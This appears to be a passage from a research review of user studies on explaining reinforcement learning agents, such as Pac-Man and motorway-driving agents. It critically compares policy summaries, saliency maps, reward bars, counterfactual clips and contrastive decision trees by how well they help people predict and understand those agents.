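Van der Waa and colleagues, whose method turns a user's question into a foil policy, ran a pilot survey with 82 people. The survey used a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. Participants saw explanations in pairs and chose the one that better helped them understand the agent. They then said which properties had guided their choices. They tended to favour explanations of the agent's whole strategy over those of its next action, and explanations with ample information over short ones.

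This seems to be only weak support for the complaint that single steps explain too little. The researchers point out that the best next move was usually obvious in such a small grid, so people may have found an explanation of it trivial. Some of the explanations were contrastive and others listed all the consequences, but the published results don't show which kind people preferred. The survey also didn't test whether people learned more from the explanations they preferred.

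Zhang and colleagues asked eight experienced strategy-game players to rate CausalXRL, their causal graphs for one such game, MicroRTS. On a scale from 1 to 5, most of the average scores for understandability, satisfaction and sufficiency were above 4, as were all the average scores for trust. They reported no ratings of other explanations for comparison. The players also had a researcher at hand. One player was puzzled by a pair of arrows showing that two types of unit each reduced the other, and recognised a trade-off in production only after the researcher explained it.

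### Predicting what the agent will do

A more demanding test is to have people predict the agent's behaviour, as Madumal and colleagues did with their causal explanations. Zhang and colleagues gave their eight players multiple-choice questions about what would happen in the next few steps of a game. All eight answers were right with the causal graph, compared with four of eight with SHAP values, even though players could look back at earlier states only when they had the SHAP values.

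If each player answered once in each condition, four did better with the graph and none did worse. Even if the graph had no effect, there would be a one-in-sixteen chance that all four players whose results differed would do better with it. Zhang and colleagues rightly call the study exploratory.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested their experiential explanations, which are sentences such as "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs". Participants who read them guessed the agent's actions correctly more often than participants who read other standard types of explanation. They also found the experiential explanations more understandable, satisfying, complete, useful and accurate.

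People can predict an agent's actions correctly even if the explanation they were given isn't the agent's real reason. For example, someone who learns that a robot keeps away from stairs can correctly predict many of its turns, including some that it made for another reason. The influence predictors behind these explanations don't establish the real reason either. That reason matters a lot to someone who has to repair the robot, but little to someone who only has to walk past it.

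The prediction test in *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) shows less than it seems to. The researchers trained a decision tree to imitate an agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man, then gave 50 people the tree and four game states. Participants had to work out which action the tree would choose in each state. The researchers recorded their answers and response times, and asked at the end how much they trusted the tree.

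The right answer was the tree's action, not the original agent's, so a perfect score would show only that people can follow the tree. The tree's features are numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, with names such as "feature 13", so a participant could answer everything correctly without learning whether the agent responds to ghosts. No group received a different kind of explanation for comparison. The questions also may not match the published tree. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12 that run into the thousands, while the path that Qian and colleagues describe tests features 13, 7 and 11 against thresholds of about 1, 2 and 20.

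Saliency maps have done poorly at helping people predict an agent's actions. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) describes two earlier experiments that tested this, one by Iyer and colleagues and one by Anderson and colleagues, and neither found a clear advantage from using the maps.

### Choosing which scenes to show

Every study of local explanations must choose which states to explain, and this choice can matter more than the explanations. HIGHLIGHTS, a program by Dan Amir and Ofra Amir, chooses states automatically. It runs the agent in a simulator, scores each state's importance by the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values, and shows short clips of play around the top-scoring states. Together, the clips form a global explanation called a policy summary.

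The most important states are often alike, so five clips could show nearly the same scene five times. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one only if the new state scores higher. This way, less important but different scenes can stay in the summary.

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three Ms. Pac-Man agents that had trained for different lengths of time. In two experiments, 40 and 48 people watched summaries of two agents and chose the better player. They were right more often with either version of HIGHLIGHTS than with clips drawn at random from the agents' play.

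Huber and colleagues repeated this with neural-network agents and added saliency maps. One agent learned from the game's normal score, one was rewarded only for power pills, and one had an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. Some of the agents' nine actions do the same thing and are hardly ever tried, so the researchers measured the gap between the best and second-best Q-values instead. They divided 133 people into four groups, who saw either random clips or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without a green heat map over the game.

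In one task, participants chose which of two agents should play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the higher scorer. In the other, they selected the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, and lost points for wrong selections:

| Group | Better agent chosen | Score for important objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random clips | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random clips with heat maps | 65% | 0.73 |
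| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | 70% | 2.50 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with heat maps | 71% | 2.55 |

Better clips helped in both tasks, although their lead in choosing agents was not statistically significant when both groups had heat maps. The heat maps themselves produced no significant improvement anywhere. Their best result was the rise from 54% to 65%, with a p-value of 0.062. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the maps made none, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.)

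Huber and colleagues tested only whether the heat maps improved the score, which fell from 1.50 to 0.73, and the p-value was 0.965. A test of whether the maps lowered it would have given about 0.035. Because the study made so many comparisons, that isn't strong evidence that heat maps mislead people, but it is about as good as the evidence that they help.

There are several likely reasons for the poor result. The maps moved with the video, which made them hard to follow. People also didn't know how to read them. In pilot tests, some thought an agent was good because its attention was spread over the whole screen, when it had not yet learned what to attend to. Huber and colleagues also found that the maps hardly depended on which action they were supposed to explain, so even a viewer who could read them well couldn't use them to learn why the agent went left rather than right.

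The maps did seem to teach people that the agents mainly focused on the area around Pac-Man. Participants who had maps correctly wrote this more often than those who didn't. With HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, the score for these written descriptions was 1.50 without maps and 2.13 with them (p = 0.088).

### Working out what the agent wants

Reward bars, which display a separate Q-value for each reward type, have done better than heat maps. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents with different priorities to drive on a simulated motorway or play Ms. Pac-Man. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right. For each pair of reward types, participants said whether the agent prioritized one over the other, and which, or valued both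 equally.

As in the previous study, four groups saw either HIGHLIGHTS or randomly chosen scenes, with or without an extra explanation, here reward bars. After exclusions, 127 people judged the drivers and 159 judged the Pac-Man agents. Reward bars improved the answers significantly in both games. HIGHLIGHTS helped only the Pac-Man participants who had no reward bars. Adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars made no significant difference overall.

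Combining the two explanations may have helped when an agent's preferences were close. For the driver with 8 points for speed and 5 for changing lanes, people shown both HIGHLIGHTS and bars answered correctly 55% of the time, against 44% with bars and random scenes, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS alone and 18% with neither. The groups were small and the margins of error overlap, so another study would be needed to establish a difference.

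The bars' success should be discounted somewhat. People had to name the reward the agent preferred most while looking at a chart of its expected rewards, and Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited this task too well. In Pac-Man, the researchers also chose the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars display. Finally, the groups with bars saw still images, while the groups without them saw videos.

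Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA, so the bars showed values for the separate reward types that are poor forecasts of what the agent will collect. The values still add up to the total that the agent uses to choose actions, so the bars can show its priorities, but Septon and colleagues asked no question that would have exposed the poor forecasts.

Amitai and colleagues used the same motorway to test COViz, which shows where the car would have gone after its second-best action. They ran two studies. In the first, each of 115 people saw one type of explanation for three agents. In the second, 49 people saw all three types, each with a different agent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about the agents' priorities:

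| Explanation | First study | Second study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clips of the agent's driving only | 31% | Not included |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

Combining COViz with reward bars worked significantly better than every other condition, while the difference between COViz alone and reward bars alone was not significant in either study. The combination helped most with an agent that prioritised the reward for being in the right-hand lane. That agent also has to change lanes to get there, so its driving alone doesn't show whether it prioritises changing lanes or being in the right-hand lane.

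*Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023) reports the same pattern for "contrastive highlights", which work like COViz, in studies with 90 and 50 people. It appears to be an earlier account of the same two experiments, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation. It adds that participants could also answer that the agent was indifferent, so guessing would be right a third of the time. People who saw only clips did no better than that.

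The gain from combining reward bars with video doesn't establish that people need to see both the reasons and the outcomes, because the conditions also differed in which actions the bars covered. People given only reward bars saw them for the chosen action, while people given bars and video saw bars for both the chosen action and the alternative. The second group could therefore compare the two actions reward by reward, much as in the reward difference explanation of Juozapaitis and colleagues. Some or all of the gain may have come from that comparison and not from the video. No group saw bars for both actions without the video, so the two effects can't be separated.

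The second study has another weakness, because the combination always came last, after participants had practised with the other two. The first study doesn't have this problem and found almost the same result.

An older experiment also supports combining methods, though reports of its results differ. Anderson and colleagues tested whether saliency maps and reward bars, separately or together, improved people's understanding of an agent in a simple strategy game. Amitai and colleagues report that only the combination was significantly better than no explanation. Huber and colleagues report that reward bars alone were also significantly better, and that saliency maps alone came close to significance (p = 0.086).

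### When does contrast help?

Nearly all these methods assume that people want contrastive explanations. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared contrastive explanations directly with non-contrastive ones and found that the contrastive ones never did better.

The participants had to predict the moves of an agent in a maze, using a decision tree that described its policy. Beforehand, they memorised the simple rule of another player, Alice, who goes up in the lower half of the maze, goes down in the upper half, and stays put if something is in the way. A complete tree gave the agent's action at the end of every path, while a contrastive tree gave it only where the agent differed from Alice and otherwise ended in "same as Alice".

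A contrastive tree can be shorter if the agent and Alice mostly agree, but the reader then has to recall Alice's rule and apply it. To separate these effects, the researchers varied the size of both trees. Small trees had four or five endpoints and large ones had nine or ten:

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree | Faster | Felt easier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
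| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | No significant difference | Complete |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | Complete | Complete |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | Complete | No significant difference |

None of the differences in accuracy were significant. When the trees were the same size, or the complete one was smaller, people were faster with the complete tree or found it easier. When the contrastive tree was about half the size of the complete one, the two performed about equally well. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that contrastive trees might work better than complete trees much larger than these, which people would struggle to read at all.

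The study is careful, but it excluded 36 of 87 people for failing the practice questions twice, so its results apply to people who are comfortable with diagrams.

The study also tested something different from what Miller recommended. The trees describe what the agent does but give no reasons for it, so the study can't show whether a contrastive reason is better than a complete list of causes. The participants had also learned Alice's rule only minutes earlier, whereas a bystander who asks why the robot didn't turn right already has that alternative in mind and doesn't need to memorise it.

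The task seems to matter as well. Narayanan and colleagues mention an experiment by Amitai and Amir in which people chose the better of two agents. Scenes where the agents disagreed helped them more than a complete summary of each. These participants were choosing between the two agents being contrasted and could see both on the screen, whereas participants in the maze had to remember half of the contrast. This fits the results for COViz and reward bars, where people did best when they could see both actions and the expected rewards for each.

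So contrast appears to help when people already have the foil in mind or can see it, and when leaving out the common part saves them a lot of reading. This interpretation rests on a handful of experiments that differ in many other ways, and none of them deliberately varied these two conditions.

### Evidence without a recommendation

In all these studies, people judged an agent that had already made its choice. But a doctor or dispatcher who uses a system's advice has to make the choice themselves. For such cases, Miller has proposed that the system should give the evidence for and against each option without recommending one, so that people weigh the options instead of deciding whether to accept an answer. The experiments on this proposal have tested one-off decisions, not sequences of actions.

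Reward decomposition could supply such a display. Septon and colleagues came close in their motorway study, where the bars covered all five actions the car could take. But they asked participants about the agent's priorities, so the study doesn't show whether the bars would have helped anyone drive.

A sequence of actions would also make the proposal harder to carry out, because the value of each option assumes that the agent will make all the later choices. If a person makes some of them, the evidence for turning left is based on a future that may not happen.

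### Where liking and accuracy part

Most of the studies with a right answer also asked people how they felt about the explanations. The two measures often disagree:

| Study | What people did best with | What they rated highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huber and colleagues | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips when describing strategies, but no significant difference when choosing agents |
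| Septon and colleagues, motorway | Reward bars | No difference |
| Septon and colleagues, Pac-Man | Reward bars | All three types of explanation about equally (5.34 to 5.39 out of 7), ahead of random clips (4.93) |
| Amitai and colleagues, first study | COViz and reward bars together | No significant difference |
| Amitai and colleagues, second study | COViz and reward bars together | COViz alone |
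| Alabdulkarim and colleagues | Experiential explanations | Experiential explanations |

Preference and accuracy conflicted most sharply in the second study by Amitai and colleagues. COViz had the lowest accuracy of the three methods, but 28 of the 49 participants ranked it first. The combination had the highest accuracy, and 26 participants ranked it last. One wrote that it was "too confusing for me". In the first study, people who saw the plain clips did no better than guessing, yet they reported the highest average satisfaction, at 5.4 out of 7. The difference in satisfaction was not significant, but these results don't suggest that satisfaction tracks understanding.

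People's confidence was also a poor guide to how well they understood the agent. In the first study, confidence averaged 4.04 out of 5 with COViz and 4.03 with the combination, although the COViz group got 42% of the answers right and the combination group got 64%.

Septon and colleagues conclude from their results that researchers should measure performance objectively. There is a strong case for this when the purpose is to predict or debug an agent. Ratings are still somewhat informative, because people may not use an explanation they dislike. In the study by Huber and colleagues, people mentioned the heat maps in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers, even though the maps were on screen throughout. Amitai and colleagues suggest showing the parts of a combined explanation one at a time and letting users decide how much to see.

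The usefulness of an objective measure also depends on its task. Following a decision tree, reading the tallest bar off a chart and picking the better of two Pac-Man players all have right answers, but they test different abilities. None of these studies asked people to give the reasons for and against a particular action and then checked those reasons against the agent's own values. That would most directly test whether a bystander had learned why the robot turned left rather than right.

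The simplicity of the games also limits the conclusions. The motorway agents had only three positive reward types, all with everyday names, and the researchers had set the rewards far apart to make the agents behave differently. Septon and colleagues suspect that HIGHLIGHTS failed there because the motorway allows too few kinds of behaviour for a summary to be informative. Summaries might therefore help more in a more complicated world, but reward bars might help less, since twenty bars with technical names would be much harder to read than three.

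The researchers also chose which scenes the participants saw. When Amitai and colleagues repeated their study with scenes sampled by how often they occurred, all the explanations helped in informative scenes. In less informative scenes, participants did worse than a coin toss with every method except the combination. A bystander asks about whatever the robot has just done, which will often be a less informative scene.
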